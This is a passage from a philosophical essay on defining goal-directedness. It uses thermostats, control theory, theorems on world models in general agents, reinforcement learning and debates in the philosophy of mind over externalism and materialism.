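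This doesn't show that the thermostat has no goal, because the definition classifies actions, not the systems that perform them. A hungry rat that has just been put in a box with a lever doesn't yet know that pressing the lever produces food, so a press would not count as goal-directed. But the rat already wants food, which is why it is exploring the box. If it acquired the goal only when it discovered how the lever worked, the goal could not explain the exploring that led to the discovery.

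A defender of the belief criterion could answer that the rat knows other ways of getting food, but people can have goals without knowing any way to achieve them. Someone alone with a crying baby for the first time may want the crying to stop but have no idea what would stop it, so they try one thing after another. The belief criterion therefore plausibly explains what makes an action a means to a goal, but it does not settle what it is to have the goal.

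Some psychologists would also drop the criterion for actions. *GOALIATH* suggests that the two criteria contain "unnecessary theoretical overhead". In one of the three perspectives on goals it draws on, goals define what individuals pursue "regardless of awareness or volition". *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* prefers to call an action goal-directed if it correlates more strongly with the presence or absence of desired outcomes than with particular contexts. For example, if Tom has a beer after work because he wants to get drunk, he would accept another drink with the same effect. This definition doesn't refer to knowledge, but it does refer to the environment, which supplies both the contexts and the outcomes. It also relies on "desired", which is close to what a definition of goals should explain.

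### Must a good regulator be a model?

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem about control. The usual summary is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. This appears to mean that anything that controls a system well has to contain a model of it. If so, a thermostat that works must know more than it seems to.

In the theorem, the state S of the system and the response R of the regulator together determine an outcome Z. A good regulator is one that makes the entropy of Z as low as possible, where entropy measures how varied the outcomes are:

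H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log<sub>2</sub> p(z)

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and one bit if there are two equally likely outcomes. Conant and Ashby also assumed that the regulator is as simple as possible among those that achieve the minimum entropy. They proved that such a regulator has one fixed response to each state of the system, so R is a function of S. They called this function a model because it maps the system's states onto the regulator's, although it may map several states onto one.

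This is a very weak sense of "model". Suppose a device has to keep a lamp's light constant while the mains voltage fluctuates, and it does so by leaving the lamp off. The outcome is always darkness, so its entropy is zero. The device responds the same way to every voltage, which counts as a function of the voltage. By the theorem's standard it is a perfect regulator and a model of the mains, yet nobody could learn anything about the voltage by examining it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) criticises the theorem on these grounds. It points out that the regulator's policy could assign the same action to every state, and it doesn't accept a fixed policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

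Even with a richer notion of a model, the theorem would apply only to the best possible regulators. The heater described earlier, whose output is proportional to the shortfall, is not one of them, because the weather still slightly affects the temperature it senses.

Control theory has a more exact result, the internal model principle, which B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham published in 1976. Roughly, to remove the error completely for a whole class of disturbances, and to keep doing so when the controlled system's properties change slightly, a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances.

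The heater shows how this works. With the dial at 20 °C and an unheated temperature of 5 °C, it settled at 19.71 °C and never quite reached 20. Suppose we replace its rule with one that adds a fraction c of the current shortfall to the heating at each step:

u<sub>t+1</sub> = u<sub>t</sub> + c(r − p<sub>t</sub>)

As before, u is the heating, r the setting and p the sensed temperature. The heating now stops changing only when p equals r, so the room reaches exactly 20 °C, with the heating at 15 degrees, provided c is not too large. When there is no shortfall, the rule reduces to u<sub>t+1</sub> = u<sub>t</sub>, which is also the rule for weather that stays the same. In that sense the heater contains a model of constant weather.

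The heater has no model of changing weather. If the unheated temperature falls by one degree at every step and c is 0.5, the room settles two degrees below the setting, because only a shortfall of that size makes the heating rise fast enough to keep up. To eliminate the error, the heater would also have to track how fast the weather was changing.

The improved heater has knowledge that the original lacks, since its stored value of 15 reflects how cold the room would be without heating. This knowledge removes the last 0.29 degrees of error. But both heaters have the same reference value of 20 °C, and it would be strange to say that only the one that reaches it exactly has a goal. The principle describes what a system needs for complete success, rather than what it needs to have a goal.

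### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues asked whether an agent can become good at a wide range of tasks without learning how its environment works. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent can reach every state from every other. They define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities.

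A goal in their framework is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The researchers give the agent a goal, and it selects actions. They assume only that, for every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. They then prove that anyone who can observe its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

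|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if an event happens half the time and an agent is at least half as successful as the best possible agent at goals with 101 subgoals, the error is at most 0.1. For goals with 10,001 subgoals, it is at most 0.01.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70% of the time. We give the robot a goal with two ways to succeed: over ten pushes, the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot must choose one with its first action. When r is 6, "more than six" has a 65% chance, so a perfect agent chooses that. When r is 7, "at most seven" has a 62% chance, so the agent switches. From the point where it switches, we can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less accurate.

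Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that violated the assumptions. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose at random. The result applies to a randomising agent only if it is more than half as successful as the best possible agent. An agent that successful can't avoid learning about its environment by acting randomly. The paper also shows that the agent doesn't need to handle as wide a range of goals as the original theorem required.

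Neither result makes a world model part of having a goal. The theorems assume that the agent has a goal, which it receives as an input, and show what it must have learned to pursue many such goals well. Richens and colleagues say that they aren't offering a complete definition of goal-directed behaviour. They also prove that an agent can be perfect at single-step goals even though its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities, because it needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

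The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information needed to reconstruct the environment, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. An outsider could therefore extract a world model from an agent that makes no predictions itself. Richens and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows.

If the theorem is right, an agent without a world model can't be good at a wide range of long tasks, but it may still have a goal. Imagine a robot that enters an unfamiliar building with a stored image of the exit sign. It has no map, so at first it wanders, comparing what it sees with the image. After an hour it has a map and could reach the exit from anywhere, but the image was directing its search before it had learned anything about the building. The image specifies only what would count as finding the exit, not where the exit is or whether the building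 has one, so storing it doesn't amount to knowing anything about the building.

### Goals that combine with knowledge

Another reason to include knowledge is that goals seem to combine with it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* gives the example of a runner who wants to avoid injury and then learns that regular stretching helps. The runner starts to stretch, although the goal hasn't changed. According to the paper, this ability to combine with knowledge of the world is "perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behavior".

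The paper also shows why it matters that goals can combine before an agent decides what to do. In one situation, a rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and in another it wants the big cheese and a small pink one. In each case it takes a detour to collect the small cheese. If we average the two routes, the rat may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. If we combine the goals first and then work out a route, it collects all three. Knowledge can combine with a goal in a similar way. If a corridor closes, a robot with a map and a stored exit can change its route without changing its goal.

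The hallmark is a good sign of a goal, because a system that passes this test must keep its goal separate from its information. But that separation counts against making knowledge part of the definition. If we erase the robot's map and keep the stored exit, the goal has no information to combine with. If we then give the robot a new map, it will head for the same exit. While it had no map, the robot still had a state that could combine with knowledge, so a system can have this capacity without having the knowledge.

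A stricter definition could require the capacity to use new facts. Even a thermostat has this capacity on a tiny scale if it adds a correction to its sensor reading. If we discover that its sensor reads three degrees too high, we can enter a correction of −3, and the heating then behaves differently while the dial stays at 20. The thermostat can learn only one number, compared with the runner's vast range of possible facts, but it is hard to identify a point between them at which goals begin. *The syntax and semantics of goals* doesn't require such a point, and says that the properties it attributes to goals are not meant as necessary and sufficient conditions.

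### Goals that a system doesn't know it has

A chess program can have a rule that scores positions without containing any description of itself as trying to win. If that rule is its goal, a system can have a goal it doesn't know about.

*Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* goes further and proposes agents that cannot find out. Part of such an agent's utility function is a black box. The agent can submit a possible state of the world and receive a score, but it can't examine or change the function that produces the score. Once it has chosen an action, it forgets the score of the state it was aiming for. Its total score is

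u = u′(s) − k

where u′(s) is the hidden score for state s, and k is a penalty for whatever the agent knows about the hidden function. If the agent behaves badly, its designers will correct it, and the correction will teach it something about the function. The paper argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent would therefore work out what its designers want and do that. It offers no experiments, on the grounds that existing agents could not yet model other minds well enough.

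This design is a less clear example of an unknown goal than it seems. The paper claims that the agent would follow its designers' wishes whatever the hidden function was. If so, replacing the function would not redirect the agent, so the function would fail the redirection condition. The agent's effective goal would be to avoid the penalty, the part of the utility function it does know. A simpler agent with the black box but no penalty is a clearer example. It would choose whichever available state scored highest, and putting a different function in the box would change its choices, although it could never say what it was trying to achieve.

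A system can also believe that it has a goal when it has none. In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) developed algorithms for a program that starts with no information about its goals, its abilities or its environment. Much as an outside observer might, the program watches its own actions and learns what each one requires and changes, and which final situation its behaviour could be described as aiming at.

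Botelho and colleagues imagine a robot that follows instructions to weld panels onto car doors and then fit the doors to cars. They hold that it has no goals at first, because it only follows its program. After using the algorithms, it comes to see itself as trying to bring about a situation in which the panels are on the doors and the doors are on the cars. It discovers that the welding has to come first, since it can't weld a door that is already on a car. It can also explain that it picked up the torch to make the welding possible, not as a goal in itself.

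Botelho and colleagues distinguish seeing oneself as having a goal from adopting it. A system adopts a goal when it shapes its later behaviour to achieve that goal, and they built an agent that did so by feeding its discovered goals into a planning algorithm. The four conditions are consistent with this distinction. Before adoption, the description of the finished cars is only a belief that the robot holds about itself, and the robot does not compare possible actions with it. After adoption, the robot uses the same description to select its actions. If a programmer changed the description to specify doors without panels, a robot that had adopted the goal would stop welding, but one that merely believed it had the goal would keep welding.

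## Can an internal state settle what the goal is in any environment?

Two rooms are both at 16 °C, and each contains the same controller with its dial at 20. In one room, the controller runs a machine that warms the air when the controller's output is positive and cools it when the output is negative. In the other, an installer has connected the machine backwards, so a positive output cools the air. If we ignore the heat that leaks through the walls, the temperature p changes at the rate

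dp/dt = ak(r − p)

where r is the setting and k is the controller's gain. The number a says how quickly one unit of output changes the temperature, and in which direction, so it describes the machine and the room rather than the controller. After t minutes, the error is

r − p = 4e<sup>−akt</sup>

If ak is 0.1 per minute, the error falls from 4 degrees to about 1.5 in ten minutes, and the room reaches 18.5 °C. Reversing the connection changes the sign of a, so ak becomes −0.1. The error then grows to about 10.9 degrees in the same time, and the room cools to 9.1 °C.

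The two controllers have the same internal state. The one in the cold room either has the goal of 20 °C and is failing to reach it, has some other goal, or has no goal.

The most we could say about the machine's goal is that it is to get away from the setting on the dial. If the room starts below 20 °C, the machine cools it as far as it can, and if someone carries in a hot stove, it brings the temperature down again. But if the room starts at 24 °C, the same machine heats it as far as it can. It also starts heating if someone turns the dial down to 14 while the room is at 16. A goal of making the room as cold as possible would explain the cooling but not the heating.

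As with the controller wired to an air conditioner, a definition that requires negative feedback implies that this controller has no goal, while the four-condition definition implies that it still has the goal of 20 °C and is failing to reach it. The second answer is plausible, because a driver whose steering works backwards still wants to stay on the road while the car swerves off it. But the driver would soon try turning the wheel the other way, and the controller makes no such correction.

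The same controller could also have a use in which moving away from r is correct. For example, engineers sometimes need a memory circuit whose signal moves away from a middle value and settles at one of two extremes, "on" or "off". If they built one from this controller, with r as the middle value, nobody would say that it kept failing to reach r. Yet the controller's output is zero at r in both the circuit and the heated room. We can infer from the zero output that r is special, but not whether the system is seeking r or avoiding it.

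If a controller has more internal structure, how it treats its own signals can determine whether it seeks r or avoids it. Suppose that every ten minutes the controller compares its current error with the error it stored ten minutes earlier, and reverses its output if the error has grown. In the room with the reversed machine, the error would rise from 4 degrees to 10.9, then fall to 4 and then to 1.5, so the room would reach 18.5 °C after half an hour. A controller with the opposite rule, which reverses its output whenever the error shrinks, would end up driving the temperature away from r in either room.

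This mechanism requires a stored reading, which is a small amount of knowledge. A plain thermostat doesn't have the mechanism. If we say that it keeps its goal when someone miswires it, we are relying partly on what we know thermostats are for.

### One signal, two quantities

Another problem remains even when the wiring is right. Suppose the controller's sensor is a sealed, flexible capsule of gas. Its volume V is roughly

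V = cT/P

where T is the absolute temperature, P is the pressure of the surrounding air and c is a constant. In a laboratory where the pressure never changes, the capsule's size tracks the temperature. In a chamber where the temperature never changes, it tracks the pressure. If the capsule swells by one per cent, either the laboratory has warmed by about three degrees or the pressure in the chamber has dropped by about one per cent.

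In both places, the controller cuts its output when the capsule swells beyond a set size. In the laboratory, the output drives a heater, so the room cools again. In the chamber, it drives a pump that removes air against a steady inflow, so the pressure rises again. Both systems work properly and their controllers are identical, but it is natural to say that one has the goal of maintaining 20 °C and the other of maintaining normal atmospheric pressure.

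Philosophers of mind have long argued about whether the states that explain an agent's behaviour depend only on its internal physical states. *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness* uses "individualism" for the view that they do. Externalists hold that these explanations must refer to the agent's surroundings, so physically identical people might differ psychologically.

The best-known example is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its lakes and taps contain some other chemical instead of water. *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* explains that, according to individualism, you and your molecule-for-molecule counterpart there are psychologically identical. An externalist would say that when you are both thirsty, you want water and your counterpart wants the other liquid. The philosopher Tyler Burge extended this kind of argument to many of the states psychologists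 use in their explanations, including those in David Marr's computational theory of vision.

One can accept externalism about content without accepting it about mechanisms. In *Reply to Matthen*, Egan (2014) holds that the same computational mechanism might have different contents in a different environment, but that these contents are not part of what makes it that mechanism. According to *Content, Computation and Externalism*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor also came to combine these views, though he had earlier argued that psychological content depends only on what is inside the individual. For the controllers, this would mean that the mechanism is the same in the laboratory and the chamber, but its goal has different content in each.

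Neuroscientists face a practical version of the question. In *Computational Externalism*, Richmond asks whether they can work out the brain's functional structure from its internal causes alone, or whether they must also study its surroundings. A wiring diagram of the capsule's controller would not reveal whether the controller regulated temperature or pressure.

### Goals stated over a system's own signals

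An internalist can reply that the controllers in the laboratory and the chamber have the same goal, which is a capsule of the set size. This goal refers only to a signal inside the system, so a controller would have the same goal even in a drawer.

The drawback of defining goals by internal states is that a thermostat's goal would no longer be about the room, and a mouse's goal would no longer be about cheese. A system would succeed whenever its internal signal had the right value. A thermostat with a lit match under its sensor would achieve its goal even if the room was cold, and so would a missile that hit a decoy. People's goals are even harder to describe this way, because parents who want their children to be safe don't just want reassuring phone calls.

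It would also be difficult for two systems to share a goal. A thermostat with a metal strip and one with an electronic sensor can both be set to 20 °C, but the first responds to how far the strip bends and the second to a difference in voltage. If their goals were about these signals, they would have no goal in common.

Shagrir points out in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that the same physical state can have different mathematical contents under different interpretations. For example, a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high computes "and" if a high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if it stands for "false". An internalist can avoid this problem by stating the goal in terms of the voltages themselves, but then the goal is even further from being about the world.

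A compromise is that the internal state fixes only a rule that gives the goal's content in each environment. For the capsule, the content is 20 °C where its size tracks temperature and normal pressure where its size tracks pressure. An internal state could then settle what the goal would be in any environment, but the actual goal would also depend on which environment the system is in.

The compromise needs an account of what a signal tracks. In a sea full of decoys, a torpedo's signal tracks "ships or decoys", so the rule implies that decoys are among the torpedo's proper targets and that no decoy could fool it. To say that its target is ships alone, we need some fact besides the current correlation between the signal and its causes.

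### What history adds

Many philosophers look to a system's history to settle what its internal states represent. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) illustrates Fred Dretske's version of this approach with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Pecking at them brings palatable food, so the bird learns to peck when its visual system is in that state. On Dretske's theory, the state now represents red pellets because its correlation with them helps explain why it came to cause pecking. Similarly, if a torpedo had learned to follow a sound because the sound came from ships, its target would be ships, even if it later met decoys.

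Butlin objects that Dretske's theory of agency counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, meets the theory's conditions. Some pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and the network learned to answer "panda" partly because of that correlation. But AlexNet pursues no goal. Its training was supervised, so it received the correct answer for each image, and its own answers had no effect on which image came next.

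In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system receives only a numerical reward, and its actions affect the situation it faces next. In the method called Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each step, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it has just received, γ is a discount on later rewards and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state.

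Suppose that in a simple game, opening a gate earns no points but leads to a treasure worth 10, while picking up a coin earns 1 point and ends the round. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program adjusts each estimate by half the difference. The first time the program takes the treasure, its estimate for that action rises to 5. The next time it opens the gate, its estimate for opening the gate rises to half of 0.9 × 5, or 2.25. That is more than the coin's 1 point, so the program now rates the gate above the coin because the gate leads to the treasure.

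Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour. He argues that a system has goals only if its actions result from learning that is sensitive to such consequences. This excludes programs that plan using a model their programmer supplied, because they don't learn. Traditional chess programs are presumably among them.

He also said in 2022 that language models trained only to predict the next word were not agents. Companies now also train language models by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, and these models should count as agents by his criterion.

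Butlin argues that an account based only on present causes would have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games by Q-learning, because neither does much reasoning before it responds. The objection is fair, but the four-condition definition draws the line elsewhere. It clearly includes R-Max, a program that looks several steps ahead using one table of the rewards it expects in each state and another of where each action leads. If someone changed the reward table, R-Max would immediately plan a route to a different state. DQN has no separate reward table, so redirecting it would normally mean retraining it.

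Suppose a factory fault produces a chip whose contents exactly match those of a trained R-Max program. This duplicate has never learned anything, but it chooses the same actions as the original and would change its actions in the same way if someone edited its rewards. On Butlin's account, it has no goal. He likewise accepts that "swampman", a perfect replica of a living adult that emerges from a swamp by chance, would not immediately be an agent. His position is consistent, but if the duplicate does the same things without a goal, it is hard to see how the original's goal helps explain what the original does.

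Copies cause a further difficulty. Butlin denies that a system trained by supervised learning to imitate a reinforcement learner is an agent, because the imitator's own training took no account of consequences. But he still counts a reinforcement learner as an agent after engineers freeze it so that it can no longer learn. Suppose the frozen system is a table with one action for each state. An imitator trained on the whole table would end up with an identical table, and so would a computer that copied the file. Copying a file takes no more account of consequences than imitation does, so if the copy is an agent, the imitator should be one too. But if the copy isn't an agent, few AI systems in use are, because companies run copies of the models they trained.

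History is more useful for identifying errors. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 °C keeps a room at 17 °C because its sensor reads three degrees too high. If the thermostat had come together by accident, nothing would make 17 °C the wrong temperature for it. A manufacturer's calibration of the dial would give us a reason to call the reading wrong. So a system's history may help determine what its goal is about, even if the system could have a goal without that history.

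The bird's training still doesn't completely determine what its goal is. If every red pellet the bird ate was also round, we can't tell from its training whether it learned to seek red things or round things.

### Fields around the entity and inside the agent

The biologist Daniel McShea looks for the source of a system's goals in its present surroundings. On his web page *Teleology*, he proposes that every goal-directed entity moves within a larger field that directs it. The field is present wherever the entity starts and almost anywhere it strays, which explains both plasticity and persistence.

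One of McShea's examples is the dung beetle, which rolls its ball in a straight line away from the dung pile so that other beetles can't steal it. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, describe an experiment in which researchers used head shields to block beetles' view of the night sky. These beetles became disoriented, while beetles that could see the Milky Way followed straight lines. On McShea's theory, the Milky Way is the field that directs the beetle.

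Babcock and McShea (2021) conclude in *An externalist teleology* that guidance always comes from outside the entity it guides. They distinguish guidance from mechanism. A homing torpedo needs its electronics, but the information about where the ship is comes from the sound around the torpedo. Similarly, young sunflowers have internal mechanisms for turning, but they stop turning from east to west in a greenhouse with a fixed light.

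This argument shows that a system needs outside information to find its target, but it doesn't show that this information determines what the target is. Sea turtles use the Earth's magnetic field to return to the beaches where they hatched. If two turtles from different beaches set off from the same place, they swim in different directions even though the field is the same, so something inside them must differ.

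Babcock and McShea discuss a case like the reversed heater, except that the reversal happens inside the organism. The organism moves towards light in one phase of its life and away from it in another because a genetic switch has changed. They reply that there are two goal-directed systems. In one, the light directs the organism's movement, and in the other, something larger than the gene, probably a chemical gradient in the body, directs the switch. But whatever set the switch, its current position determines whether the organism seeks light or avoids it.

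Babcock and McShea's concept of a field is also very broad. They count the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic as a field, because caribou herds move towards areas with fewer of them. Their theory counts even a ball in a bowl as goal-directed, though only minimally, so it doesn't exclude the marble.

A field only has to be external to the entity it guides, which may be a small part of an organism. Babcock and McShea give the example of an electrical field that is inside a flatworm but outside its cells. Researchers cut off the worm's head and tail and altered the electrical state of the remaining body, which then grew a head at each end. It did so again after later cuts, although its genes had not changed.

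Babcock and McShea treat intentions similarly. While someone is planning to buy bread, their thoughts may wander to the car keys or the traffic, but the intention keeps bringing them back to the bread. They describe the intention as a field that surrounds conscious thought, outside the thinking but within the person.

McShea had earlier applied the idea to machines in *Machine wanting* (2013), where he suggests that human wanting probably involves a mechanism that generates behaviour inside some kind of neural field. The field could in principle contain the mechanism virtually, so ordinary computers might be able to simulate wanting, but he sees reasons to think that physical containment works better and may need new hardware. The evidence for such a neural field is thin. In *The hierarchical organization of goal directedness in thought and action* (2016), McShea infers it from the structure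 of other goal-directed systems and admits that he has no idea how to do the research this suggests.

An internal definition can fit this version of the theory, because a lasting state that steers faster processes within the same agent works much like a stored reference value, whether or not it physically surrounds anything.

Babcock and McShea would reply that these inner fields have outer fields above them. The smell of a bakery can prompt the intention to buy bread, and natural selection shaped the fields that guide an embryo's growth. But a shopper who can no longer smell the bakery can still want the bread, and McShea notes in *Teleology* that selection doesn't direct a bacterium as it swims.

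### Where the boundary lies

McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, reject the choice between internal and external guidance, which they think rests on an assumption that goal-directed entities are always whole organisms. The controllers also raise the question of what counts as the system. The reversed connection is part of the environment if the system is the controller alone, but it is internal if the system is the whole room. In that case, the fact that the capsule's size tracks temperature rather than pressure is internal too, so the room's internal state settles far more about the goal than the controller's does.

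But any goal becomes internal if we draw the system's boundary widely enough, so we need an independent reason for where we draw it. One option, as with the animats, is to count the parts that move together as a single system. The thermostat is then the box on the wall. Its internal state fixes the reference value and the rule that gives the goal's content in each environment, but that content also depends on the wiring and the surroundings.

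This boundary can be hard to find in AI systems. According to McShea and Babcock, fields from mobile phone masts direct self-driving cars to their destinations. If a car stores its destination in its own memory, it can use the signals to work out where it is, but the state that specifies where it is going is inside the car. If a company's computer stores the destination instead and sends the car one turn at a time, the car contains no such state, and the goal belongs to the larger system of car and computer. A passenger could not tell the two arrangements apart until the connection failed, after which only the first car would still have a destination.

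## Are goals defined this way compatible with materialism?

Materialism is the view that everything, minds included, is physical or wholly constituted by the physical. A car that stores its destination in memory seems compatible with this view, because the stored destination is just a state of the car's electronics. But philosophers have found goals hard to reconcile with materialism for three reasons. First, people explain what a system does now by outcomes that lie in the future or never happen. Second, they explain a person's movements by the person's purposes, although nerves and muscles seem to explain the same movements completely. Third, a system with a goal can succeed or fail, whereas physics describes only what happens.

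### Outcomes that never happen

Scheffler's cat sits by the mousehole in order to catch a mouse, but no mouse comes. Catching a mouse can't have caused the cat to sit there, because it never happened. Even if the cat had caught a mouse at five o'clock, that couldn't have caused it to sit there at four, unless causes can work backwards in time.

The usual answer is that something already in the cat at four o'clock causes it to sit there. The philosopher Margaret Boden defended it in her 1972 book *Purposive Explanation in Psychology*, using computer programs as her main analogy. Colby (1973) summarises her argument in *Book Review*: a system's behaviour is directed by its concept or model of the goal-state, not by the goal-state itself, which does not yet exist.

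The model can be very simple. In the room with the open window, the heating runs because the thermostat's reading is below its setting. Both exist inside the thermostat at that moment, the setting as the position of a contact and the reading as the bend of a metal strip, so a room at 20 °C plays no part in causing the heating to run.

A physical state can specify something that doesn't exist. A relation normally requires both of the things it relates to exist, but the stopping condition in the four-condition definition requires only that a certain reading would stop the heating, not a relation to a warm room. Whether the reading would do so depends on how the thermostat's contact and strip are arranged. An architect's drawing similarly specifies where the kitchen would be in a house that is never built, although the drawing, unlike the thermostat's switch, needs a reader.

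What the setting refers to in the outside world may depend on more than this arrangement, as the gas capsule example showed. This is a problem for purely internal definitions but not for materialism, because the capsule's surroundings and history are also physical.

### Armstrong's account of purpose

The philosopher David Armstrong gave the best-known materialist account of purpose in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968). According to *Materialism, Then and Now* (2020), he conceded a lot to behaviourism but held that mental states are inner states that act as causes. In the book, he therefore treats purposive activity as activity with a mental cause.

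In *Armstrong's Just-so story about Consciousness*, Stoljar sets out a two-step argument for materialism. The first step defines mental states as states apt to produce certain kinds of behaviour. The second is the scientific finding that the states that produce this behaviour are states of the central nervous system. It follows that mental states are physical.

For Armstrong, a purpose is an "information-sensitive mental cause". Suppose you want a drink. The desire will usually cause you to get one, but it will normally go away if you notice that you already have a drink in your hand. Some desires are sensitive to information less directly. If you want to be warm and learn that you are, you still want to be warm, but you will normally form new desires, such as a desire to stay warm.

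Knowledge comes back into the definition here because a desire has to respond to what the person learns. A false belief that you had a drink would presumably remove the desire too, so Armstrong's account can satisfy the weaker restriction on knowledge, which allows false beliefs, but not the stronger one. Even if a desire needs only the capacity to respond to information, and none ever arrives, a thermostat lacks that capacity as Stoljar explains it, because it is a capacity to respond to the person's other beliefs and desires, and a thermostat has neither. A thermostat's setting also stays the same when the room reaches 20 °C. The heating responds to the information instead, which is why the four-condition definition requires sensitivity in the comparison and not in the goal state.

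Armstrong sometimes required even more knowledge. He argued that when a purposive activity is itself mental, as in mental arithmetic, people must be aware of their own mental states, since otherwise they wouldn't know which step came next. Stoljar replies that the next step only has to depend on the result of the previous one. Someone multiplying two numbers is thinking about the numbers, not about their own psychology. Armstrong noticed that people sometimes solve complex problems in their sleep. He suggested that they are aware of their mental states but unaware of being aware, which Stoljar finds implausible. Stoljar is right that purposive mental activity doesn't require awareness of one's own mental states.

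A materialist could drop sensitivity to information from the definition of a goal. The argument for materialism depends on the claims that purposes are inner causes and that those causes turn out to be physical, and neither claim is about what the system knows.

### Do physical causes leave purposes anything to do?

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) that purposive and mechanistic explanations differ in kind. A purposive explanation picks out one privileged result, which comes about unless something interferes. Newton's principle of inertia, which is mechanistic, doesn't pick out any direction in which bodies naturally tend to move.

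Control systems weaken this contrast. A thermostat set to 20 °C and connected to both a heater and a cooler brings a room to that temperature from above or below, so 20 °C is a privileged result. The arrangement of the parts favours 20 °C, although no law of physics does, and turning the dial makes another temperature the privileged one.

Taylor also argued that part of what we mean by saying that someone intends to do something is that they will do it if nothing interferes. He concluded that the link between intention and action is not a regularity that scientists discovered, so no deeper regularity could explain it. He still thought that only empirical research could decide between the two kinds of explanation, and that there was not yet enough evidence. In a later essay, *How is mechanism conceivable?*, he asked whether a neurophysiological account of behaviour has to be a mechanist one,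 and observed that both answers seem to have solid arguments.

Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, used Taylor's point about meaning in a more radical argument. He imagined a complete neurophysiological theory of human movement. Its laws would say that whenever an organism with a certain structure is in a certain neural state, it makes a certain movement. They wouldn't mention purposes. In his example, the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof, and the man climbs a ladder to get it back. Malcolm argued that if the man's neural states are sufficient for every movement he makes on the ladder, he would have made the same movements even if he hadn't wanted his hat, so wanting it didn't cause them.

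He compared this with a man who turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric mechanism opens the door. The man didn't open the door, because turning the knob had no effect on the door. Similarly, if we had a complete account of the nerves and muscles, we couldn't say that the man moved his hand.

Malcolm concluded that if such a theory is true, nobody has any purposes or intentions. He argued that asserting something is an intentional act, so anyone who asserts the theory thereby shows that it is false. He accepted that this doesn't prove the theory false, since it could have been true of a world whose organisms never asserted anything.

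The argument depends on the step from "the neural state was sufficient" to "the man would have moved anyway". Alvin Goldman attacked this step in 1969. He agreed that, leaving aside cases where another cause would have been enough, an intention can cause behaviour only if the behaviour would not have happened without it. But he denied that an intention is unnecessary whenever a neural state is sufficient.

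A thermostat shows why the step fails. With the dial at 20 and the room at 16 °C, the position of the contact and the bend of the strip are enough to close the switch. An engineer could describe all this without using the word "setting". Yet if the dial had been at 10, the contact would have been somewhere else and the switch would have stayed open. The setting made a difference because it was part of that sufficient physical state. The hidden mechanism in the door, by contrast, would have opened the door whatever happened to the knob.

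Malcolm anticipated the reply that the man's intention is identical with a state of his brain. He thought it meaningless to look for an intention's location in the brain, and hopeless to explain how having an intention and being in a neural state could be the same property. Armstrong's definition answers the objection about location. If an intention is whatever inner state plays a certain part in producing behaviour, then anyone who finds that state has found the intention, just as someone who opens a thermostat can find its setting.

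This also answers Taylor's argument about meaning. A poison, by definition, harms people who take enough of it, unless something such as an antidote interferes. Chemists can still discover that cyanide is a poison and explain how it works. Similarly, a goal may by definition lead to suitable behaviour if nothing interferes, but neuroscientists could still discover which state is the goal and how it produces the behaviour.

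Boden argued for compatibility before her 1972 book, in *Intentionality and physical systems* (Boden, 1970). She held that psychological and physical descriptions of a person are logically distinct and that neither translates into the other, but that the features the psychological description picks out may still depend entirely on physical processes. In the 1972 book, according to Colby, she argued that mechanistic explanations can't replace purposive ones without losing explanatory power.

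Some philosophers still side with Malcolm. For example, Williamson argues in *Mechanism and Rationality* that the two kinds of explanation are incompatible, and defends this view against several compatibilist theories. Malcolm himself was less certain. In a postscript, he admitted that he was "not entirely convinced" and hadn't really proved that one sequence of movements couldn't have both a complete neurophysiological explanation and a complete purposive one.

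### One goal in different materials

Malcolm's objection about properties has some merit. Having a setting of 20 °C can't be the same property as having a contact in a certain position, because an electronic thermostat has no such contact and stores its setting as a pattern of charge in a memory chip. A third device might store it as the height of a float in a tube.

Philosophers call this multiple realisability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* describes it as the idea that many different physical types can realise a given mental state, so a detailed understanding of one of them, such as the brain, won't reveal the fundamental nature of mind. The idea became the favourite argument of the functionalists, who define mental states by what they do.

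Multiple realisability rules out the simplest kind of materialism, which identifies each type of goal with one type of physical state, but it is compatible with the view that every individual goal is a physical state. The contact, the charge and the float are all physical, and each counts as a setting because it meets the four conditions in its own device.

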